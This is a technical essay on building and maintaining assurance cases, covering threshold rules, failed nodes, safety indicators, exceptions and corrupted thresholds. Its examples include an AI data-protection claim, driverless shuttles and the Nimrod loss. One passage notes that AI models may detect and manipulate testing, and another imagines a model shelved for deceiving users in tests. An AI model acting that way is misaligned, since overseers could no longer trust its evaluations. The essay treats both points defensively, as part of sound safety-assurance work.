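This improves on an average that reports only the final number, because a manager at FairOrg can find the failed branch and see which test caused the failure. But the reply addresses only whether people can see the failure, and the objection is also about whether the root claim is true. FairOrg's board claimed that its systems maintain both data protection and adversarial resistance. By the firm's own threshold, they don't maintain adversarial resistance, so the claim is false even with an exception record attached.

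The green result does support a weaker claim, that the weighted success rate of the seven controls is at least 80%. But the board claimed more than that, and the rate doesn't show how many leaks or successful attacks to expect. Lupo and colleagues also suggest that FairOrg can confirm compliance with the guardrail because its data branch did well. But the guardrail requires protection of the AI system as well as data governance, so the failed branch matters there too.

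Failures also become harder to see as results move up. A director who oversees 200 systems, each green with an exception, would have to read 200 records to learn which failures are dangerous, a distinction the colour was supposed to show. One failure might involve old files without labels and another an agent that anyone can take over.

Lupo and colleagues were stricter when they judged other people's work. They scored 13 existing assurance frameworks on governance, operations and audit, and did not let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, because they held that continuous auditing needs all three. FairOrg's claim likewise needs both of its branches.

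### The case against strict rules

Almost any large tree will fail if every node must pass. Suppose each of the 110 pieces of evidence in Diemert and Weber's average case has one test, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a system that meets its threshold. A system that meets every threshold would pass all 110 tests about once in 280 attempts.

Some failures are real but trivial. FairOrg's labelling score is 0.78 because some older files still need labels. If those files are lunch menus, delaying a release for them makes little sense. A rule that delays it anyway also gives staff a reason to lower the threshold to 0.75 or leave out any test that might fail, and the tree would then pass more often but contain less information.

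Graydon and Holloway, who object to masking, don't think every failed test should block a system. A tester may have misread the requirement or carried out the procedure incorrectly. Even a real flaw may be better left alone if fixing it could introduce a more dangerous one. They ask that someone investigate the cause before deciding to overlook the result.

Sorting the possible failures by the harm they could do can make a strict rule workable. Bloomfield and Rushby do this for the doubts that remain in an argument. Developers must remove or reduce any doubt that is significant on its own, may leave a limited number of minor ones, and can ignore negligible ones.

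Under the same categories, the parent passes if there are no significant failures and the number of minor ones stays below a set limit. The author can derive that limit from the tolerable harm. If FairOrg tolerates two leaks a year and each minor failure adds at most 0.02, ten minor failures add at most 0.2 leaks a year, and 100 could use up the whole tolerance. The author has to decide which failures count as minor before seeing the results, since any failure can look minor when a release depends on calling it that.

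A trivial failure can also suggest that the node is badly worded. If the parent remains true when a child fails, the child wasn't necessary for the parent to be true, at least at that threshold. For example, data protection requires labels only on sensitive files. If the threshold is "at least 99% of sensitive files carry a label", unlabelled lunch menus can't cause a failure, but an unlabelled payroll folder might. "All must pass" is then a reasonable rule for this node.

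### Choosing a rule for each node

Different nodes in one tree can use different rules. The author can choose them from the top down:

1. Write the parent as a full sentence. For each child, imagine that it is false and that all the others are perfect. If the parent would then be false, the child is a must-pass node. If this is true of every child, the rule is "all must pass".
2. If the parent promises a minimum level in every condition, use the weakest child, and compare each child's failure rate with its own limit.
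3. If the parent is about a total or an overall rate, use a weighted average or a sum. Take the weights from measured shares of use and harm, and check that the children don't overlap or leave gaps. Add a must-pass minimum for any group of people or type of harm that the others must not offset.
4. If the children are alternative ways to secure the same result, let the parent pass when one of them meets the parent's whole threshold. Give credit for a combination only after testing it as a whole.
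5. If single failures do little harm, set a maximum number of them.
6. Try extreme values. Set each child to zero with the others perfect, then set every child exactly at its threshold. If the parent's verdict looks wrong in any of these cases, change the rule or the thresholds.
7. Record the rule before the results come in. Lee and colleagues ask for this whenever a safety case combines several thresholds, along with an analysis of how the measures are correlated and a reason for any order of priority among them.

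At the root of FairOrg's tree, the first step is enough. The claim joins two things with "and", so both branches must pass.

The user interaction branch needs more care because its tests measure different things. The attack test measures the outcome that matters, whereas the other two check whether particular defences are in place. If the attackers faced the complete system, the score of 0.70 already includes the effect of those defences, and averaging in the other two scores counts it twice. If the test ran without the defences, 0.70 may be too low for the deployed agent. For example, if the runtime protection stopped 80% of the attacks that get past the agent, only 6% of all attacks would succeed. But the published score of 0.80 comes from a check that the protection is active, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the protection stops. FairOrg should attack the agent as deployed, with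 all its defences on, and make that result the must-pass node.

In the data protection branch, the first two tests measure consecutive steps. The policy stops Copilot from summarising files with a sensitive label, so it can't protect a sensitive file that has no label. If 78% of sensitive files have labels and the policy works for 85% of those, it protects 66% of sensitive files. The audit log can help FairOrg investigate a leak, but it doesn't prevent one, so its 0.95 shouldn't raise the score. Under these assumptions, the branch falls well short of its 0.80 threshold, although it appeared to pass at 0.85.

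## What a failed node should change in the argument and in the system's use

The staff assistant gave 25 bad answers in 1,000, so it missed its 98% threshold. The obvious explanation is that it invents too much, but it's also possible that the reviewers marked good answers as bad, that 98% is the wrong threshold, or that the argument lacks a claim it needs. Only the first explanation necessarily requires a better assistant, so a team keen to release has an incentive to prefer one of the others.

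### Finding the cause

| Cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system is worse than claimed | Test the same version on a fresh sample | Improve the system or claim less, then test again on new cases |
| The evidence is faulty | Re-mark some passes as well as the failures, and confirm which version the team tested | Correct the fault and repeat the test, keeping the first result on file |
| The threshold is wrong | Derive it again from the tolerable harm without looking at the score | Change it, with the agreement of whoever accepted the risk |
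| The argument is incomplete | Look for a case in which every child passes and the parent is still false | Add the missing claim with its own test, or narrow the parent |

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, sort reasons for doubt by what they attack. For example, someone might argue that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda. Harry may have renounced his citizenship, which makes the conclusion false. He may have been born in London, which makes the evidence false. Or his parents may have been foreigners who were not settled in Bermuda, in which case being born there does not show whether he is British. In an assurance case, these doubts correspond to a bad system, faulty evidence and an incomplete argument. The scheme has no category for a wrong threshold, because it takes the claim as given.

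Goodenough and colleagues list some typical faults in test results: the method of judging success may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the system, or the testers may be mistaken about which parts of a program the test ran. They had undeserved passes in mind, but the same faults can also cause undeserved failures.

Rechecking only the failures can make a node appear to pass when it should still fail. Suppose a second reviewer rereads the assistant's 25 bad answers and finds that 8 were correct. That leaves 17 bad answers, for a score of 98.3%, and the node appears to pass. The reviewer then rereads 200 of the 975 answers marked as good and finds two missed inventions, which suggests about ten across all 975. The corrected total is about 27 bad answers, so the score is slightly worse than before.

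Correcting a threshold after a node fails can be legitimate. Suppose the prescription system scores 99.97% against its threshold of 99.98%, and the health service then learns that it will handle 500,000 prescriptions a year, not a million. The same tolerance of two harmed patients now gives a threshold of 99.96%, so the node passes. If the volume stays at a million and a manager raises the tolerance to three patients, the threshold falls to 99.97% and the node also passes, but only because the manager has accepted more harm, a decision that belongs to the people who set the tolerance.

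Gaps in an argument usually become apparent when a parent node fails its own test even though its child nodes passed. SMIRK collided twice in runs where it braked on time, which would have revealed such a gap beneath a claim that it prevents collisions.

When nobody finds the cause of the failure, it is sensible to assume that the system is at fault. A system already in use should run under that assumption while the investigation continues.

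### Which claims lose support

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for tracing a failure upwards through the argument. A claim is true if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is weak, and false if the evidence contradicts it, as when tests reveal failures. These three values are close to pass, inconclusive and fail.

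A false child normally makes its parent unsupported, not false. Suppose the argument is "if every listed hazard is under control, the shuttle is safe", and one hazard turns out not to be under control. The argument then no longer supports the claim that the shuttle is safe. But concluding that the shuttle is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, since that hazard might be harmless on this route.

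When a parent claim means the same as its children combined, one false child makes the parent false. For example, "SMIRK avoids both missed pedestrians and ghost braking" is false if either half is false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this rule, but their software does not apply it because the software doesn't interpret the wording of claims. Goal Structuring Notation is looser still, marking a refuted claim with a large X and leaving the effect on other claims to expert judgement.

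An unsupported claim and a false one have the same effect on a release decision, because in either case the developer has not shown that the top claim holds. Once the system is in use, they require different responses. An unsupported claim needs better evidence, perhaps with temporary limits on the system's use, whereas a false claim means that people are exposed to a risk the argument had ruled out.

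Which claims a failure affects also depends on its cause. When SMIRK's pedestrian network exceeded the 0.1% limit on false detections, the ghost-braking subclaim failed, and so did the top claim, but the subclaim about missed pedestrians was unaffected. If bad labels had caused the result, both subclaims would have become unsupported, including the one that had passed, because both tests used the same labelled images. A developer who traces only upwards from the failed node would miss the effect on the other subclaim.

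Doubt about a step can arguably spread down the tree too. If a step near the top is wrong, everything beneath it may be good support for the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give rules only for spreading doubt upwards, because they see no uncontested way to calculate which lower parts need changing.

A parent claim may still hold if another line of support meets the claim's whole threshold and the failure is not itself evidence against the claim.

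### How far a design margin reaches

Failures low in the tree are more common and less serious than failures at the top, because backups and safety margins stop many of them from spreading. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through a case in which the margin holds once and then fails.

An aircraft steers itself along the centreline of a wet runway at dusk, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the network goes wrong, one barrier should disengage it, and emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft runs off the side. In flight tests, disengagement worked 24 times out of 32 (75%). From this, Denney and Pai derive an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

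Suppose the operators delay disengagement to get more use out of the runway, and the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations, which breaches the indicator. Adding the new results to the old ones lowers the barrier's estimated success rate to 30 out of 42, or 71%. The estimated frequency of hidden runway markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these raise the probability of an overrun from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.49 times the approved baseline. The risk stays in the "low" category, and Denney and Pai suggest that the change may be acceptable.

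Then the operators relax the emergency braking as well. The probability of an overrun rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the baseline, and the system misses its safety target, possibly before any aircraft has overrun the runway. The first failure had already used up some of the safety margin, leaving too little for the second. Whoever approves a relaxation should therefore compare the whole system's performance with the original baseline, not with last month's performance.

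Denney and Pai offer these numbers only as an illustration, but two features of the calculation would make the first failure look less serious than it is. First, the 32 flight tests took place before the operators changed the barrier, so they are partly evidence about a different system. The success rate in the ten later operations alone is 60%. Second, the risk category is wide. The example also sets a target for this scenario of one overrun in 100,000 operations, which even the baseline of 1.6 exceeds. The assurance case should state the margin as a number, because a failure can use up most of it without changing the risk category.

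### Indicators that can disprove a claim but not prove it

The runway indicator is a safety performance indicator (SPI), which compares a measured value with a threshold while the product is in development or use. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to attach SPIs to claims in the safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a breach of the threshold means that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach.

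This asymmetry has two causes. First, an SPI detects only some of the ways its claim can fail. Suppose the claim is that a shuttle always keeps a metre away from pedestrians, and the SPI counts the closer passes that the shuttle's sensors record. If the sensors fail to detect a pedestrian, the SPI will miss any close pass to that person. Second, a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor, so some will have no SPI.

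UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a backup. It does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone, because they reveal a problem only after the harm or near miss has happened.

The rule that a breach falsifies the claim is sound for some claims and too strong for others. One collision disproves the claim that no shuttle will strike a pedestrian, but a few failures may not disprove a claim about a rate. A runway barrier that worked exactly 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would fail three or more times in 47% of sets of ten operations, breaching its indicator without having deteriorated. The author can either collect enough data for a breach to be good evidence against the claim or write the claim about the count itself ("no more than two failures in any ten operations"). Otherwise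 a breach is a reason to investigate, and the node is inconclusive until someone has investigated.

Ratiu and colleagues want a root-cause analysis of every breach, followed by changes to the safety case, the operation or the system as needed. They concede that the cause may not be found in time. The SPIs also need separate checking.

### Doubts that may remain

Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers record an objection before anyone has proved it right. A reviewer can attach a "defeater" to any claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step, saying what may be wrong with it. Even a vague defeater, such as "I think something is missing here", makes the affected claim unsupported, and the developer has to investigate it before the case can count as complete.

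If the investigation shows that the doubt is unfounded, the claim stands again, and the defeater that recorded the doubt can stay in the file so that later reviewers need not repeat the work. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the argument and possibly the system. A third option is to accept the doubt as a residual risk. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an accepted doubt counts as false and no longer blocks any claim above it, so a case with many accepted doubts can look as clean as one with none.

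Bloomfield and Rushby put a limit on what these doubts can add up to:

P(claim is false) ≤ doubt about missing cases + doubt about the evidence + doubt about the reasoning steps

A doubt about missing cases might arise when a system can survive two simultaneous faults but a third is possible. If the probability of a third fault that matters is 0.4%, doubts about the evidence total 0.3%, and there are no other doubts, the probability that the claim is false is at most 0.7%. In the earlier example, the prescription system would harm one patient a year if its case was right and 21 if it was wrong. A doubt of 0.7% would add 0.14 patients a year to the expected harm, and the health service can decide whether that increase is acceptable.

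If a reviewer suspects that the children don't really imply the parent, Bloomfield and Rushby require someone to resolve that doubt, because the consequences could be serious. A doubt whose risk alone is above the threshold for concern can't be left unresolved either. Smaller doubts can, but they need a worst-case estimate of their combined effect. Suppose a program checker leaves 50 warnings for people to review, and each could hide a bug that causes a failure once in 100,000 hours. If the reviewers were wrong about all 50, the program would fail once in 2,000 hours.

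Acceptance should also be a conscious decision by a named person. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement" in which they judge the system safe or unsafe, or the case insufficient, and say which doubts they explored and what evidence would have proved them wrong.

A failed test rarely counts as a residual doubt, because a valid failed test shows that something is wrong, not just that it might be. The developer can accept the failure as a residual doubt only if the risk is insignificant. Any larger risk needs a repair or a formal exception.

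### Marking a claim false or lowering belief in it

Under a strict reading of UL 4600, each check either refutes the claim or leaves it unchanged. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) instead adjust belief, disbelief and uncertainty as results arrive. Their example, run in a driving simulator, is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites.

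Before deployment, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. During the simulated drives, a monitor counted a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the monitor calculated an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Belief is the number of good frames divided by the total number of frames plus 2. Disbelief and uncertainty have the same divisor, but disbelief uses the number of violations and uncertainty uses a constant of 2. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are violations, belief is 0.67, disbelief 0.17 and uncertainty 0.17.

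The method then combines this opinion with the existing one about the claim. Good frames slowly raise belief, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. This is deliberately harsher than ordinary Bayesian updating.

| Drive | Refute or leave unchanged | Adjust belief |
|---|---|---|
| Several violations | The claim is false | Belief falls, disbelief rises and uncertainty shrinks |
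| No violations | No change | Belief rises and uncertainty shrinks |
| Short drive at night | No change if there is no violation | Much of the uncertainty remains |

Adjusting belief separates the last two drives better. Neither drive breaches the indicator, so a strict argument is unchanged after both, but after the night drive the operator still knows little and should collect more data.

It also tolerates random misses better. If the network misses 4.34% of cones independently, it will miss at least one cone in about 8% of frames that contain two. Each of those frames is a violation, so a strict rule would soon refute the claim even though the network was performing exactly as specified.

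But updating belief gradually can hide a failure that a strict rule would keep in view. In one of Herd and Heinemann's drives, the network missed several cones, probably because some blocked the view of others. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered as good frames arrived, even though nobody had repaired anything. The next badly placed row of cones could cause the same failure, however many easy frames had come in between.

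The monitor's test is also easy to pass. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty road builds confidence in cone detection. A network that missed two of every five cones in every frame would detect only 60% of them but never trigger a violation, so confidence would keep rising even though the original claim of 95.66% was badly wrong.

Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that much depends on choosing good SPI thresholds, and that their calculation assumes windows are independent, which is unlikely for consecutive stretches of video. They suggest using the method to trigger action, for example when disbelief passes a set level, but waiting for a drop to persist so that operators don't overreact.

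An assurance case can use both approaches. Lowered belief is a good warning for noisy measurements such as missed cones. After a serious event, or when a must-pass node fails with enough data behind it, the claim should become false and stay false, even if later results are good, until someone has found the cause, made a repair and tested it.

### Choosing a response

Ratiu and colleagues describe operating restrictions that range from a lower speed to a ban on certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. With repairs and release decisions included, there are four main responses:

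| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Repair by a deadline | The extra harm until the repair fits within the tolerance |
| Tighter operating limits | Enforceable limits bring the risk back within the tolerance |
| Suspension | No such limit exists, or nobody knows the cause of a serious failure |
| Refusal of release | A new system or version has not met its acceptance criterion |

The driverless shuttles are allowed to drift towards the kerb five times a year. One drift in 1,000 kills someone, so this limit allows 0.005 expected deaths a year. If the shuttles drift ten times a year instead, the expected number of deaths doubles to 0.01.

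A three-month repair would allow an extra 0.00125 deaths. If other hazards are far enough below their limits to cover that, setting a deadline for the repair may be enough. But if 100 towns run the same software, the extra deaths over three months come to 0.125, so faster action is needed even though the percentage on the test report is the same. Ratiu and colleagues likewise make the time allowed depend on both the size of the fleet and the increase in risk.

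Operating limits reduce the share of failures that cause harm. A pedestrian is within reach in 10% of drifts. If half of those cases occur on the market street, avoiding that street cuts the share to 5%, and ten drifts a year again cause 0.005 deaths. The node for drifting still fails, but its parent holds for the new route only, so the top claim has to name that route and the operator has to be able to enforce it. If drivers of the support vans can send a shuttle down the market street whenever the bypass is busy, the limit does little to reduce the risk.

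Suspension is right if the shuttles drift for no known reason and the rate is rising, because the past rate is then a poor predictor of next week's. But suspension could increase the total risk if residents drive instead, and the operator should work out whether it would before a failure occurs.

Refusing to release a new version is often the mildest response, because the old version can usually stay in service.

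### The nuclear regulator's colours

A fixed schedule of responses removes some of the temptation to argue about each failure as it comes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used one for power reactors since 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process. Many inspection findings get a colour according to how much they add to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Added probability of core damage in a year |
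|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken emergency pump raises the rate of core damage by 2 in 100,000 a year until it is fixed. If it stays broken for three months, the added probability of core damage is 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. If it stays broken for a year, the finding is yellow. The same fault gets a worse colour when the operator takes longer to notice it, which gives operators a sensible incentive to find faults early.

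Performance indicators get colours too. More than three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The NRC then reads the response from an "action matrix", which looks like this in simplified form:

| Results for the plant | Response |
|---|---|
| All green | Normal inspections, and the operator corrects its own problems |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
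| One yellow, or three white in the same area | A broader inspection, with more senior NRC managers involved |
| One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting decline | A major inspection of the plant's performance, and possibly formal orders |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

The matrix accounts for accumulated failures, which a simple list of exceptions handles poorly. A single white result has a modest consequence, but three together have a larger one. The NRC also normally keeps an inspection finding in the matrix for at least four quarters, so a quick repair does not remove it immediately. The head of the NRC's staff must approve departures from the matrix, which leaves room for judgement but makes someone responsible for it.

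The scheme is less risk-based than the first table suggests. For several indicators, the NRC based the threshold between green and white on the industry's past record, to pick out unusual plants, and based the more serious thresholds on risk. The number of white results that triggers the broader inspection is also a policy choice. The NRC originally set it at two and later raised it to three.

The prescription service could build a small version of this scheme, measured in harmed patients a year. A node that adds less than 0.02 might be green, up to 0.2 white, up to 2 yellow and anything above that red. If wrong timing is expected to harm 0.25 patients against an allowance of 0.2, the excess of 0.05 is white and could carry a 90-day deadline. If wrong drugs are expected to harm 1.5 against an allowance of 1.0, the excess of 0.5 is yellow, and a pharmacist might have to check every prescription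 for the riskiest medicines until the problem is fixed. The bands only classify individual failures, so the total must still stay within two patients a year.

### Updates and models that miss their criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for updates in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, the acceptance criteria, and the benefits and risks. An update that follows an authorised plan can reach patients without a new application.

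Under the FDA's guidance on these plans, which became final in December 2024, if an update misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker should record the failure and not introduce the update. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and a maker that departs from the plan without one can be breaking the law.

Suppose a device that detects eye disease has an approved plan requiring at least 85% specificity. A new version finds more disease, but its specificity is 84%. The maker might reasonably believe that patients would be better off with the new version but can't release it under the plan. The maker can retrain the model and test it again, preferably on new images, or ask the FDA to accept a different balance between missed disease and false alarms. Meanwhile, patients still have the approved version, assuming it still meets its own thresholds.

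Developers of general-purpose AI mostly set their own release criteria. Suppose one of them shelves a model because it deceives users too often in tests, then releases a later model that passes.

To judge whether the developer was strict enough, an outsider would need to know the limits, when the developer set them, both models' scores and what changed between the two. Without this information, the outsider couldn't tell whether a later pass came from a better model, an easier test or a looser limit.

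### Hazards left open on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, blamed that safety case severely in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). He found that the people who prepared the safety case had the best opportunity to discover design flaws that had lain dormant for years. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, and the fire hazard involving the hot pipe, H73, was in both.

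An open hazard is a node that has not passed, and here it changed nothing above it in the argument. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did not read them carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable", which the review says it plainly was not. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

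Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases for aircraft, still uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls.

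A threshold of "no open hazards" would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on it. With H73 open, the top claim would have been unsupported, and the team would have had to investigate the pipe, restrict refuelling, ground the aircraft or name the person who decided to carry on. A team can evade even that rule by closing a hazard without good evidence, as the later label of "Tolerable" shows. Changing a failed node to a pass therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the original claim.

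### What a valid exception needs

Organisations sometimes proceed despite a failed node, and sometimes with good reason. A hospital, for example, may need a flawed system because the alternative is worse. The UK Ministry of Defence allows projects to pass a milestone with "caveats" when some safety information is incomplete. Its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) prompts the responsible official to consider how the people affected will learn of the limits, how the limits will be enforced, and whether they interact or create new hazards. Official guidance also warns against rushing this decision to meet a milestone and calls for a planned process for removing the caveats.

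Interactions between caveats are easy to overlook. Suppose one caveat makes the shuttles drive at half speed in rain, and another turns off a sensor that watches for trams. Each may be acceptable alone, but at half speed a shuttle spends twice as long on the tram crossing, where it most needs the sensor that has been turned off.

An exception should have an owner with the authority to accept the extra risk. A project manager can own the repair, but only the people who set the tolerance can accept expected harm that exceeds it. For risks to the public, that may mean a regulator.

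Anyone who proceeds despite a failed node has to explain why that is better than waiting. Haddon-Cave repeats the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", whose writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why this is fine. "The launch date is fixed" is an apologetic reason. "The present manual process harms more patients" could be a good one, if there are figures to support it.

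Compensating measures should bring the expected harm back within the tolerance, and someone should check that they do. The staff assistant exceeded its limit for workplace safety, giving 25 bad answers in 500 a month when the limit allowed 20. If a safety officer checks the 200 answers that concern chemicals and fire exits and catches nine errors in ten, about one bad answer will remain among them, assuming the same 5% error rate. Another 15 will remain among the 300 unchecked answers, for an expected total of 16, which is within the limit.

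An expiry date matters because temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. The record should also specify what happens if nobody has made the repair by then. The date has no effect if the exception continues by default, but if the assistant stops answering safety questions, the owner has a reason to finish the work or argue openly for an extension.

Finally, anyone who reads the top claim should see the exception there, including which node failed and what the claim now depends on. TAIP's "Green with Exceptions" label alone doesn't give those details. The company's full record might look like this:

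| Part of the exception | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed node | Safety answers free of invention: 95%, against a minimum of 96% |
| Owner | The director who approved the limit for safety questions |
| Reason | The search returns an old fire policy; the previous help desk made more errors |
| Compensating measure | A safety officer checks answers about chemicals and fire exits before staff see them |
| Expected result | 16 bad safety answers a month, against 20 allowed |
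| Expiry | After 30 days, the assistant stops answering safety questions unless it has passed a new test |
| Mark on the top claim | "Acceptable only while a safety officer checks answers about chemicals and fire exits" |

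## Checking and revising the thresholds

An exception deals with one failed node, but a set of thresholds can also be wrong. The prescription system might pass every test in its assurance case and still harm ten patients in a year, five times the number tolerated. At least one threshold would then be missing, too loose or dependent on bad data, and the test results alone wouldn't show which.

### Monitors for the indicators

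Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the safety performance indicators themselves. Their "meta-SPIs" look for signs that the indicators give too little warning, or that the organisation responds to them badly. Six of the eight look for these signals:

| Signal | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Harm occurs with no breach of any lower-level indicator | The indicators don't cover the cause of the harm |
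| A high-level claim fails with no earlier breach below it | The lower-level indicators predict poorly, and the tree needs more of them |
| New breaches of an indicator arrive before the analysis of earlier ones is complete | The team is overloaded and needs emergency measures to contain the risk |
| The same breach recurs after a repair | The repair didn't work |
| Nobody can find the cause of a breach | The system needs better diagnostics |
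| Breaches continue after the operator restricts the system's use | The restrictions are too loose, and the fleet may have to stop |

Of the other two monitors, one checks for repeated low-level breaches that give no information about what has changed. The other checks for revised indicators that still give no warning of high-level failures.

Most of these signals can appear by chance, so the monitors need thresholds of their own. The prescription system's budget allows 0.2 harmed patients a year for causes that nobody listed. One patient harmed by such a cause is therefore only a weak sign of a gap in the tree. If two are harmed in the same year, the developer should look for a missing node, because that would have less than a 2% chance of happening if the true rate were 0.2.

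The overload signal is also noisy. If breaches arrive at random, about once every 30 days, and each analysis takes ten days, there is a 28% chance that the next breach will arrive before the analysis is finished, even though the team is easily keeping up. The number of unfinished analyses is a better measure. If each analysis took 40 days and the team could do only one at a time, the backlog would grow by about three a year.

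A quiet period after a repair can make the repair look effective when it was not. Shuttles that still drift towards the kerb ten times a year on average have an 8% chance of going three months without a drift. The operator would need about 109 days without a drift to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and longer to show that it was back within the limit of five a year.

Ratiu and colleagues had not validated the monitors when they proposed them in 2024, and they called the set incomplete. Herd and Heinemann later suggested that the approach could be adapted to arguments with numerical confidence, but they didn't test it. There seems to be no published trial of the monitors.

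*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) tests whether indicators rise before incidents do. The paper correlates two indicators of control over AI agents with the incident rate a month later, in scenarios with no governance measures. The correlation was about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation and 0.4 for a small one, but about −0.5 for a large one. The paper suggests that incidents level off in a large organisation while the indicators keep rising. An alarm threshold that works in one organisation could therefore mislead another, so each operator should compare its own warnings with its own incidents. UL 4600 highly recommends this comparison, according to Ratiu and colleagues.

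Denney and Pai propose tracking the ratio of the current risk to the approved baseline over time, to detect a safety margin that is shrinking while every indicator still passes. Suppose the prescription system's estimated harm is 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 patients a year in successive quarters. The system passes each time, but at this rate it would reach the limit of two in the next quarter, so the health service should investigate now.

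### How thresholds become corrupted

A threshold can lose its meaning without anyone intending to cheat. There are five common ways:

| Corruption | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the threshold after seeing the result | The change is dated after the test, and the new value is just loose enough for a pass | Keep the old verdict on file, and have someone who hasn't seen the score derive the threshold again |
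| Developers train or tune the system to the test | The score drops on fresh cases | Have an outsider keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly |
| The test covers a favourable period | The dates differ from the plan, or some periods are missing | Fix the dates in advance and report every period |
| The measure is an easy stand-in for the claim | The measure improves but the harm doesn't fall | Check a sample of real outcomes |
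| The data source is faulty | Counts drop suddenly, or two sources disagree | Plant known failures and see how many the source records |

An organisation can effectively move a threshold by changing what counts as a failure, just as it can by setting the limit from the system's own performance. In the runway example, where the operators delayed disengagement, Denney and Pai insist that the indicator still count failures by the original rule. If the operators had also relaxed the definition so that two of the four failures counted as successes, the indicator would have stayed within its limit.

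Ordinary debugging can tune a system to its test. Suppose the staff assistant's developers correct its 25 bad answers one at a time and retest it on the same 1,000 questions. It now gives 14 bad answers, a score of 98.6%, but on 1,000 fresh questions it gives 31, a score of 96.9%. If the two sets were equally hard for it, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time, so some of the improvement is probably specific to the old questions.

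Keeping test questions secret may not be enough if an AI model can recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Checking samples from ordinary use can reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests, provided it can't distinguish those checks from normal work.

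The choice of reporting period can affect whether the assistant passes. If 2.5% of its answers are bad and the company checks 1,000 a month, the assistant has an 18% chance of scoring 98% or better in any one month and a 91% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The company could then report that month. Results can also go out of date as conditions change. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty about a claim as time passes without fresh evidence, so that an old pass gradually counts for less.

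A sensible measure can become an easy substitute for the outcome that matters, as an indicator for automated trucks in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) shows. When a truck meets conditions outside its permitted range, such as heavy snow, it should carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. The indicator is the share of these manoeuvres that succeed. If 100 trucks meet heavy snow, 60 notice it and 59 of those reach a safe state, the success rate is 98%, but only 59% of the trucks that needed to reach a safe state did so. A company that tracked only the success rate would miss the 40 trucks that didn't notice the snow. Loba and colleagues avoid this problem by also proposing an indicator for snowfall that the trucks fail to detect.

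Assessors can roughly correct for a faulty data source by planting known failures in it. If reviewers find only 40 of 50 bad answers planted in the staff assistant's logs, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too. A measured rate of 1.8% would then mean a true rate of about 2.25%, which exceeds the 2% limit. The planted answers have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the correction will be wrong.

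Data can also come from the wrong version of a system. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the version that produced it. Otherwise, good results from last year's software could hide a decline after an update.

### Revising a threshold honestly

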